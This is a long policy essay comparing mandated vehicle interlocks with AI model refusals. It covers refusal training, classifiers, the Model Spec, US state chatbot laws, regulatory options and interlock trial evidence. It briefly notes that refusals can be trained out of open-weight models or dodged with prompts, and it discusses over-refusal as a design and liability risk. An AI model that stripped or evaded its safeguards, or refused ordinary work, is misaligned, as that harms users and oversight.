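# What mandated vehicle interlocks teach about requiring refusal behavior in AI models

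## How vehicle interlocks and AI refusals restrict their users

A vehicle interlock is a device that prevents a car from operating until a safety condition is met. The most familiar is the alcohol interlock, a breath tester wired to the ignition, which courts and licensing agencies usually order for people convicted of drunk driving. For the 1974 model year, US regulators required a seat belt interlock on every new passenger car, so that the engine would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Other devices discourage drivers without blocking them. When a driver exceeds the speed limit, new cars in the European Union give a warning or push back against the accelerator.

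AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, restrict their users too. A model asked for bomb-making instructions will normally decline, which developers call a refusal. So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves what their models should refuse. Whether the law should decide this is an open question. Cars are a reasonable place to look for evidence, because governments have already imposed similar restrictions on drivers and researchers have measured the effects. How far that evidence applies to AI models depends on how each restriction works.

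### Alcohol interlocks

The driver blows into a handset before starting the car. A sensor measures the alcohol in the breath, and the engine will not start if the reading is at or above a preset level, called the set point. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, publishes voluntary specifications for these devices. Its *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013) uses a set point of 0.02 grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath for testing, a quarter of the 0.08 at which most states define drunk driving. States can choose their own set point, though most use 0.02. When one installer asked whether the set point was that low to enforce abstinence or to keep the roads safe, NHTSA answered that it was only defining a test.

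To meet the accuracy requirements, the device must never block the car in 20 trials with no alcohol. It may block the car once in 20 trials at an alcohol concentration of 0.008, and it may let the car start once in 20 at 0.032. Cigarette smoke and acetone, both common on the breath, must not trigger it.

A sober friend could blow into the device for a drunk driver, so it requires a second sample five to seven minutes after the engine starts. Failing this retest does not stop the car, presumably because an engine that cuts out in traffic is dangerous. NHTSA printed a sample data log in which a driver passes the first test at 23:16, fails the retest at 23:19, gets a warning, and switches the engine off at 00:47. The engine ran for nearly an hour and a half after the failed test. Some jurisdictions require the horn to sound in such cases. An Iowa installer told NHTSA that the threat of the horn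 did more than anything else to deter users from having someone else take the first test.

The specifications set different requirements for different kinds of circumvention, meaning attempts to get around the device. When testers try to fool the sensor with a plastic bag of air, air bubbled through warm water in a foam coffee cup, or a paper tube full of absorbent, the car must not start. When someone hot-wires or push-starts the car, the device need only record that the engine ran without a breath test. It is then up to a court or state agency to read the log and act on it, so the restriction depends on them as well as on the hardware.

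States set the interlock rules that NHTSA leaves open. Under the Florida Administrative Code, a first failed test locks the car for five minutes. A second locks it for 30 minutes and counts as a violation, after which the driver has five days to take the device in for service or face a permanent lockout. NHTSA also left it to the states whether to allow an emergency override, which lets the driver start the car without a test. One manufacturer objected that this would give a drunk driver "one free pass to drive drunk."

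### The seat belt interlock

The 1974 seat-belt interlock kept no log, involved no court, and applied to everyone. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) traces its design to the failure of a milder system. Cars from 1972 had a buzzer and a light that came on when a front-seat occupant was unbelted. Drivers soon learned to turn them off by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or by tying a knot in it so that it could not retract. NHTSA responded with a system, effective August 15, 1973, that checked the order of events. The occupant had to sit down before pulling the belt more than four inches from its stowed position or latching it, so a belt that was already buckled did not count.

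The interlock only prevented the engine from starting. If someone unbuckled during the trip, an audible warning sounded but the engine kept running. The interlock made no exception for idling or low speeds, so drivers had to fasten their belts even to move the car a few yards up a driveway. Congress soon barred NHTSA from requiring the device, which was replaced by a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds.

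### Speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance estimates the speed limit using road-sign cameras, digital maps, or both, and compares it with the speedometer reading. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made it compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, the requirement applied to new models from July 2022 and to all new cars sold from July 2024. Manufacturers can choose among four kinds of response, which warn the driver, push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, or limit the car's speed.

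The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the timings. In the warning forms, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds, and a sound or a signal through the pedal follows if the driver keeps speeding. The delay is six seconds for a car just over the limit and three for one at 130 percent of it. The sound must stop within five seconds, "in order to minimise driver annoyance." In the resisting form, the accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot for up to 20 seconds. In the limiting form, the system cuts engine power until the car settles at or slightly below the limit.

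Drivers can override even the limiting form of speed assistance by pressing the accelerator harder, and manufacturers may not design it so that drivers have to floor the pedal. The limiting resumes when, for example, the car's speed drops back to the limit. Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it switches back on the next time the car starts. The 2019 regulation requires that drivers be able to exceed the limit, so no form of speed assistance is an interlock in the strict sense.

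The accuracy standard is also looser than for breath testers. On a test drive, the system must have the right speed limit for at least 90 percent of the distance, and for at least 80 percent on each of three types of road. Errors over a tenth of the distance are easier to accept when the driver can overrule the system. The system also may not keep records of individual speeding incidents beyond what it needs to function, whereas an alcohol interlock exists partly to produce such records.

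### Passive impairment detection

"Passive" systems test drivers without requiring them to do anything extra, such as breathe into a handset. Some measure alcohol directly, either from the air around the driver or by shining infrared light into a fingertip on the start button. Others look for signs of impairment in eye movements, head position, steering and lane keeping. In 2021 the US Congress directed NHTSA to write a standard for technology that passively detects impairment and then prevents or limits the car's operation. People disagree about whether any sensor is accurate enough to be used this way on every driver.

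Europe's 2019 regulation requires a drowsiness and attention warning, which assesses the driver's alertness by analyzing the vehicle's systems and only warns the driver. The regulation also requires every new vehicle to have a standard interface for fitting an alcohol interlock later, though only some drivers ever get one.

### How an AI model comes to refuse

A model can refuse because of its training. In the first stage, it learns to continue text, which alone gives it little tendency to refuse. The developer then trains it on example conversations and on scores for its answers, which makes the answers the developer wants, including refusals, more likely. In a variant that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the company trains the model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. All this training produces a tendency to refuse, and the same request in different words may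 get a different response. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, that it can never cover every case, and that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

The other route is a classifier, a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that screens the main model's input or output. It scores how closely the user's message or the draft answer resembles a forbidden category, and the system blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold the developer picks. The threshold works like an interlock's set point, in that lowering it blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. Developers can replace a classifier without retraining the main model. But the classifier usually runs on the developer's own servers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight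 model (one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it) can run it without the classifier.

### Who writes the rules

Model developers write the closest equivalent to NHTSA's specifications. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. At its core is a ranking of instructions, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Some rules are hard, so neither developers nor users can override them. Most of these are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, or breaking the law. The rest are defaults, which instructions can override. In OpenAI's examples, a hard rule bars the model from helping with a bomb, but a user can generally ask the model to mock them because the rule against abuse is a default.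 Further safeguards apply to users under 18.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, says one section of the Spec is meant to cover every reason the company wants its models to refuse, so readers can look up what a refusal is supposed to be for. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a response to models that take more consequential actions and so need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance is now based on five values. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications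 within them, and users direct the work.

The revision seems to have changed little about refusals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The "red-line principles," the commitments on human safety and human rights that also appear in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had not changed either. One change is that users can now override the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the equivalent document, a "constitution," from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

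### Sorting the restrictions

These cases differ in who the restriction applies to, whether the user is allowed to override it, what the device or model has to detect, and who would suffer the harm. A general mandate legally requires a restriction for every user, while a targeted restriction applies only to people or uses already identified as high-risk.

| Restriction | Who it restricts | Override | What it must detect | Who bears the harm |
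|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol interlock | Mostly convicted drunk drivers | None in ordinary use; some states allow an emergency start | Alcohol in a breath sample | Driver, passengers, other road users |
| Seat belt interlock (1974 models) | Everyone in the front seats | None from the driver's seat | An occupied seat, then a belt in use | Mainly the unbelted person |
| Speed assistance (EU) | Every driver of a new car | Press harder, or switch off until the next start | The speed limit and the car's speed | Driver, passengers, other road users |
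| Passive impairment detection | Every driver of an equipped car | Depends on the standard | Alcohol, or signs of impairment | Driver, passengers, other road users |
| AI refusal under a hard rule | Every user | None | Dangerous content or purpose in a request | Often third parties, sometimes the user |
| AI refusal under a default | Every user, until an instruction changes it | An instruction from the developer or user | The same, plus what the instructions allow | Varies with the request |

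No car device matches AI refusals on every feature. The alcohol interlock protects third parties, as many refusals do, but it applies only to a small group of people whom a court has already identified and an agency supervises. The seat belt interlock applied to everyone, as refusals mostly do, but it mainly protected the person it inconvenienced. Passive impairment detection comes closest, since it would apply to every driver, infer a hidden state and protect other people, but it has been used the least on the road.

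### Where cars and AI models differ

The clearest difference between interlocks and refusals is what has to be detected. An interlock measures breath alcohol, and a laboratory can check its sensor against a sample of known strength. A model's refusal has to be based on words, and a worried parent and a poisoner could use exactly the same ones to ask which household chemicals give off toxic gas when mixed. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant has only the current interaction to go by, and seldom has information about what the user intends, how the answer will be used, or which other safeguards are in place. The difference doesn't always hold, since some requests are objectionable whatever their purpose, and using a camera to detect impairment from eye movements also requires inference. Still, nobody can calibrate a refusal the way a technician calibrates a breath tester, and error rates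 from cars may tell us little about error rates for models.

Interlocks and refusals also withhold different things. An interlock keeps a car from moving, and a moving car is itself dangerous. A refusal withholds information or help that someone would usually still have to act on to cause an injury, and the same information may be available in a library or from another model. A refusal can also be partial, since a model can explain how a poison works without explaining how to make it, while a starter motor either turns or does not. When a block is a mistake, a stranded driver knows at once what has gone wrong, but someone who gets a vague or incomplete answer may never find out that there was a better one.

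For a legal mandate, the more important difference is that an altered model can be copied. People have to defeat interlocks one car at a time, and doing so tends to leave a broken seal or a log entry. Someone who trains the refusals out of an open-weight model can post the altered version for anyone to download, and there is no seal to inspect and nobody reading a log. When a model stays on a developer's servers, users can only try to get around its refusals through prompts.

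Finally, AI rules can change quickly. NHTSA first asked for comments on its voluntary interlock specifications in February 2006, published the revision in May 2013 and put it into effect a year later. European speed assistance must stay accurate for at least 14 years after a car leaves the factory. An AI developer can rewrite a rule or adjust a classifier for all its users overnight. This makes mistakes easier to fix than in a fleet of cars, but it also makes it easier to weaken a safeguard without anyone outside noticing. The trained model's behavior changes more slowly. OpenAI writes its Spec to run up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and warns that training may lag behind the text. A measured refusal rate therefore describes one version at one date, whereas drivers kept the 1974 cars, and their interlocks, for years.

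## Four views on whether the law should require refusals

Developers still write most of the rules about what a model refuses, but some US states have written their own since 2025. Nearly all of the state rules concern companion chatbots (chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user), and most of the rules protect children. The state laws cover much less than developers' own rules. For example, none of the laws described here requires a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions.

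People disagree about how much further the law should go. Some want it to require refusals no matter who is asking. Others want it to leave model behavior alone, arguing that a model usually can't detect what makes a request harmful. A compromise is to restrict only risky users or uses, for instance by checking ages or closing accounts after misuse. Still others would let developers design their models as they please but make them pay when a defect hurts someone. Several of the people quoted below hold more than one of these views.

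### What the law already requires

New York's law came first. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani). It covers users of every age. It requires the chatbot to intervene but not to refuse. On its face, the law would let a chatbot show the hotline number and continue the conversation, as long as the operator's efforts were reasonable overall.

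California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, comes closer to requiring refusals. Under LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), an operator must keep its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content." This resembles an interlock, except that the company has to meet the condition instead of the user. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the minor every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

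In September 2026 Newsom signed a much more detailed statute, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after what the bill's authors call "coaching by ChatGPT" in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. It keeps SB 243's self-harm protocol for all users and replaces the rules for minors. Operators that admit users under 18 must now take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from doing any of fourteen things with those users, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, producing sexual material, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, and encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot.

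Only some of these are refusals. A teenager might well ask for a romantic role-play, and the chatbot would have to decline. Excessive flattery, though, is usually unprompted. Much of Adam's Law therefore regulates the chatbot's manner and how long children can use it. By default, a child gets one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change this.

Under California's statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported a stricter rule, that operators will have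 to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The handover between the two California laws may also leave the state's chatbot statutes with weaker protections for minors in the first half of 2027 than they have now. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect, which for most California statutes means January 1, but the replacement rules don't start until July 1, 2027. A separate bill on sexual material, which GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) summarizes, could narrow the gap if it became law.

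New York added its own rules for minors in October 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. The banned features include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm and having sexually explicit conversations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $25,000, and Levy adds that a court could shut down the chatbot.

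Other states have moved in the same direction. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although its list names only eleven. All of them require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders. Tennessee has a narrower rule, which Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes as a ban on AI systems presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June.

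Congress has passed nothing comparable. A Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills in August 2026, some of them dealing with chatbots, but the House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators Kim and Husted have proposed barring chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported. Another bill, S. 1837, would let people sue over intimate depictions generated with AI without their consent, though it would not directly require a model to refuse anything. The Senate passed it in January, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for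 online safety legislation*.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress enacted it in that form, some of the state rules above might no longer apply.

California's two statutes and New York's 2025 law require "reasonable" measures or efforts, or simply a protocol. They don't specify how often a chatbot may fail or how many innocent conversations it may interrupt, which leaves much for courts and auditors to settle. China, by contrast, has a standard with numerical refusal rates.

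### Requiring refusals of everyone

Supporters of a general mandate argue that a safeguard has to work whatever the user wants, because the people who most need protection are often the least likely to choose it. Someone planning suicide will probably not look for a safety setting, and someone planning a poisoning would switch it off. The seat belt buzzer had a similar problem, since the drivers it was meant for were the ones with a reason to defeat it, and some knotted their belts to silence it.

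Campaigners make this argument mainly about children. Adam Raine's parents said that companion chatbots "were unleashed on our kids with vastly inadequate protections." James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026), warned that a chatbot "can quickly turn from being a homework helper to a sexualized relationship." If that is right, asking parents to choose carefully won't help much, because a chatbot's behavior can change after they approve it. Newsom made a related point when he signed the California laws, which also covered social media, saying that parents "can't compete with the engineering."

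The argument about competition is that a developer who refuses alone may lose customers to one who doesn't, and that a law binding every developer removes this disadvantage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, said that technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety for too long. The sponsors of a federal liability bill similarly complain in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that companies often prefer to get their product to market quickly. The argument depends on customers leaving over refusals, but neither source offers evidence that they do.

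OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." This fits the competition argument, since a company that already has safeguards loses little from a rule that also binds its rivals. But it is weak evidence for that argument, because OpenAI also faces lawsuits over harm to young users and so has other reasons to support a child-safety law.

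The case for a general mandate is strongest when the user would hurt someone else. When an adult asks for help with something that endangers only themselves, there is a serious argument for letting them decide, but the potential victim of a poisoning or a bombing has not chosen the risk. For the same reason, nobody suggests letting drivers opt out of drunk driving laws. Yet the AI laws enacted so far focus much more on harm to the user than on harm to others. This may have more to do with politics than logic, since legislators can agree on protecting children when they agree on little else.

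The campaigners' documents therefore don't fully support a mandate covering adults. They show why children need protection that doesn't depend on their own choices. Anyone who wants to extend that protection to adults must also argue either that it prevents harm to others or that adults should be protected from themselves. States have already acted on the second argument, mainly in the self-harm protocols.

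Still, rules for children can end up applying to everyone. Adam's Law requires an operator either to determine users' ages through a system set up by another California law or to apply the children's protections to all users. A company that doesn't want to check ages could therefore apply the children's restrictions to adults too. MultiState notes that some states apply their restrictions to everyone to avoid age verification.

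### Leaving model behavior out of the law

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against relying on refusals. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mostly about where to put defenses against misuse, and doesn't specifically discuss laws that require refusals. But if they are right, such a law would often require something a model cannot do.

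Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email might only mention an approaching deadline and ask the recipient to click to complete a form, as thousands of ordinary office emails do. The web page behind the link is what makes the email malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show that page to the model. So the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

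Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of harmful requests that look like harmless ones. A would-be bioterrorist needs help obtaining materials and culturing cells, and most of the questions they would ask are about biology in general. To be certain of never helping such a person, a model would have to refuse to assist with bioengineering. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A student's homework question also looks the same whether or not the teacher has allowed AI.

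In each case, the person making the request controls what information the model gets. Better training can't fix this, because the missing information was never in the conversation. A model pushed to refuse more will miss harmful requests that look innocent and block innocent ones that look harmful, "like an overzealous censor." The essay recommends putting defenses where the damage happens, such as the scanners that email providers already run on incoming messages.

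The essay accepts that some content is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse those requests. They first put intimate images made without consent in the same category, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured agreed. A model can reliably refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. They think many developers are right to do that, because losing the ability to generate nudes matters much less than losing the ability to write emails.

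That footnote correction matters because it means a model's lack of context doesn't settle whether it should refuse. The model has equally little context in both cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor reach opposite conclusions because a mistaken refusal does more harm in one than in the other. A legislator could accept everything they say about context and still require refusals wherever the potential harm is severe and few legitimate uses would be lost, as might be true of instructions for producing a nerve agent.

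Cullen O'Keefe raised a related objection in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). O'Keefe agrees with many of the essay's points but thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either one are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse has some use.

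The essay's estimates of how much models add to existing dangers also need redoing, because models have become far more capable since 2024. At that time, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the extra risk from open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for intimate images. The essay's point about context has held up better, though not completely, since a model that can read a user's files or remember months of conversations has more to go on than one that sees a single message. Adam's Law limits this context for children by turning off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default, except for information the chatbot needs to keep the child safe.

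Car safety gives some indirect support to the argument from context. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. They call this "downstream" safety. Work on the most capable AI models is usually "upstream," meaning that it examines what a model could do in general, such as explain how to make bombs. A speed limiter at least has an estimate of which road the car is on, but a legal rule about what a general-purpose model must refuse has to work without equivalent information about context.

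The other part of the case is that mandates suppress lawful speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued this against a separate bill restricting "addictive" social media features for users under 16, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. According to Lecher, the group objected that the bill defined those features so broadly that it would amount to a ban and would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences." That objection doesn't necessarily apply to chatbots, and Lecher says the chatbot law has broader support, but the drafting problem is similar. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support," and a cautious company might comply by making its chatbot turn away any teenager who mentions being lonely. The legislature seems to have seen this risk, since the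 statute expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

Mandates also cost money. When California's legislature considered a sister bill, the American Innovators Network, a startup group, objected that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, while a children's advocacy institute at the University of San Diego objected that the bill was too weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* records both objections. The final version of Adam's Law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032, but not from its restrictions.

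### Restricting only risky users and uses

Like the alcohol interlock, a targeted restriction on AI would leave most users alone. Children are the obvious group to single out, and the state laws mostly do so.

To restrict children, however, a company has to know which users are children. New York's 2026 law requires providers to offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on a government ID, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California requires companies to request an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, so a chatbot company doesn't have to collect documents itself.

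The analogy with alcohol interlocks is weaker here, because drivers with a clean record don't have to prove they are sober to start their cars, while an age check applies to every user, including the adults it isn't meant to restrict. People may also hesitate to ask about a medical or legal problem if they have just identified themselves to the company. California's approach reduces these burdens, but it relies on the age that someone entered when they set up the device.

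Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that policymakers should promote parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose criticizes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans as ineffective approaches carried over from social media. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose worries that these could create a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and fails to protect children.

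Parental controls depend on parents, so a child whose parents never open the settings gets whatever the company chose. Adam's Law addresses this weakness by making the restrictive settings the default and locking them unless a parent links an account. This combines a targeted restriction with something close to a mandate.

The law can also target particular uses. California forbids a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless it was designed for that purpose and the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. A general chatbot might therefore refuse a request that a medical one would answer. California also exempts chatbots that a university provides only for education or an employer provides only for its staff. A similar principle would let verified security researchers or biologists get answers that other people don't, as some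 developers already allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor support sanctions after misuse. They think it is much easier to identify a malicious user afterwards than to make a model recognize a malicious request. A model has to accept or refuse each request separately, within seconds, while an investigator can spend days reviewing hundreds of requests from the same account and connect them to an actual attack. The prospect of losing an account or facing prosecution might also deter people. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This monitoring is a bit like the data log on an alcohol interlock, which lets an official see a pattern of behavior that no single breath test would show.

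They admit that there was no reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. Closing an account also comes too late if the user needed only one answer, and monitoring can't reach someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Identifying risky adults in advance is harder. A drunk-driving conviction is a fairly good sign that someone might drive drunk again, and it comes from a court that weighed evidence and allowed an appeal. Nothing comparable exists for people who might misuse a chatbot. Age is easy to define but is a poor guide to intent, and most people who ask alarming questions have ordinary reasons. Targeted restrictions therefore seem better suited to protecting children, or to giving professionals access to specialist knowledge, than to stopping an adult with no record who intends harm.

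### Making developers pay for defects

The law could make developers pay for the injuries their models cause instead of telling them what their models must refuse. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed this in the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. Hawley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that parents can already sue over a faulty toy car that hurts their child, and that the law should treat AI the same way.

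The AI LEAD Act would use compensation mainly as a means to change how companies design their products. Durbin said in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, that the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind." The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which endorsed the bill, argued that strong product liability gives companies a reason to consider safety throughout design and development, not only after something has gone wrong. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues somewhat more narrowly in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that high-risk AI systems should count as products.

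Liability has an advantage over a list of banned outputs because it also covers dangers the legislature didn't foresee. California's legislators listed fourteen kinds of behavior in 2026. If chatbots start harming children in a fifteenth way, the list won't cover it until legislators amend it, but a general rule against defective design would already apply. Liability also lets a developer choose the cheapest effective safeguard, which might be a refusal for one product and an age limit, a human reviewer or a warning for another. The developer knows far more than a legislature does about what each would cost.

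The developer may not always be the right defendant. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if a model's safety depends on its context, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy." They mention the least cost avoider principle, which places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For a phishing email, that could be the email provider. Narayanan and Kapoor still believe that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, since developers profit from the beneficial uses. They regret that the law has no tool to make developers do so.

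Lawsuits are also slow, they begin only after someone has been hurt, and some claims never reach a court. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate panel in November 2026 that if a case can only end in secret arbitration, the victim has a right to sue "in name only." She was speaking about the gaming platform Roblox, whose terms, according to Hawley, send disputes to private arbitration. Hawley and Durbin have introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor has been harmed online. Liability for AI would probably need the same protection, since chatbot companies can put arbitration clauses in their terms too.

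Liability also gives developers a reason to make their models refuse too much. A family can sue over an answer that contributed to a death, but someone who got a useless answer to a reasonable question has usually lost too little to hire a lawyer. Once one jury decides that the lack of some safeguard was a defect, other developers will hurry to add it. The result might look much like a mandate, except that jurors would have chosen it one case at a time, instead of a regulator weighing the drawbacks for all users.

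State laws already combine liability with mandates in different ways. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and Orrick reports that Oregon's law also sets damages of $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a child or parent has to show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. In all these cases the legislature has said what the company must do, so the injured person doesn't have to persuade a court that the design was defective.

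### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement between these views is over six questions. Most of them are at least partly factual, and vehicle restrictions offer some evidence on each.

1. Do blocks reduce harm? A general mandate makes sense only if stopping the request prevents some of the injuries. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for many kinds of misuse, because the hard and dangerous steps come after the model has answered. Blocking a car is a more direct intervention, so success there would show that blocks can work without showing that refusals do.

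2. Will the public put up with them? Adam's Law passed almost unanimously, but it mainly restricts children. The votes say little about how adults would react to a chatbot that refused them by law. Anyone who wants a general mandate needs it to outlast the first wave of complaints, which the seat belt interlock did not.

3. Is a restriction that the user can override enough? If a warning or a default changes most people's behavior, the law could leave the final choice with the user and avoid much of the objection about lawful speech. This might work for carelessness and for some risks to oneself. It is hard to see it working on someone who has already decided to hurt another person.

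4. How accurate does a block have to be? Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between emails and nude images suggests that there is no single answer, since a tolerable error rate depends on what people lose when the system gets it wrong. It also depends on how many of the people it screens are dangerous. If very few are, even a good detector will mostly block the innocent.

5. Do users go elsewhere? If people who meet a refusal simply switch to another model, a mandate mostly inconveniences those who stay. But substitution takes some effort, and a teenager in distress may not make it, while a determined criminal probably will. The same problem affects account bans and liability, neither of which does much about an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

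6. Who should answer for a missing safeguard? It could be the developer, the company that built a product on the model, or the user who misused it. A mandate raises a further problem, which is whether a company that did everything the statute required should still have to pay when someone gets hurt. California has partly answered this. Adam's Law doesn't relieve an operator of its duties under other laws, so a family could still sue over a safeguard that the statute never mentions.

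## Does blocking reduce harm? The evidence from alcohol interlocks

Alcohol interlocks are the best-studied of the vehicle restrictions. Researchers have tested them in randomized trials and tracked drivers afterwards through arrest and crash records. Most studies count arrests or convictions for drunk driving, which roughly indicate how often people drive drunk. By some estimates, a person drives drunk at least 200 times for each arrest. Crashes matter more, but they are rarer and harder to attribute to alcohol, and the evidence on them is much less consistent.

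### While the device is in the car

*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and Williams, 1999) reports the first randomized trial, which took place in Maryland. The 1,387 drivers each had several alcohol offenses and had applied to get their licenses back, and a board of physicians had judged them fit to drive again. The state randomly assigned 698 to a license that allowed them to drive only cars with an interlock for one year. The other 689 got the usual conditions, which barred them from driving after drinking any alcohol and generally required them to report to a probation monitor. During the year, 2.4 percent of the interlock group and 6.7 percent of the control group committed an alcohol-related traffic violation, so the interlock group's risk was 64 percent lower.

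The study tested a licensing program as well as a device. About 64 percent of the interlock group had a device for at least part of the year. Another 23 percent signed a waiver, mostly because they had no car, and 14 percent never complied and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues counted all of them in the interlock group. That was the right choice, because people who comply with an order probably differ from people who don't, and dropping the people who didn't comply would have made the program look better than it was.

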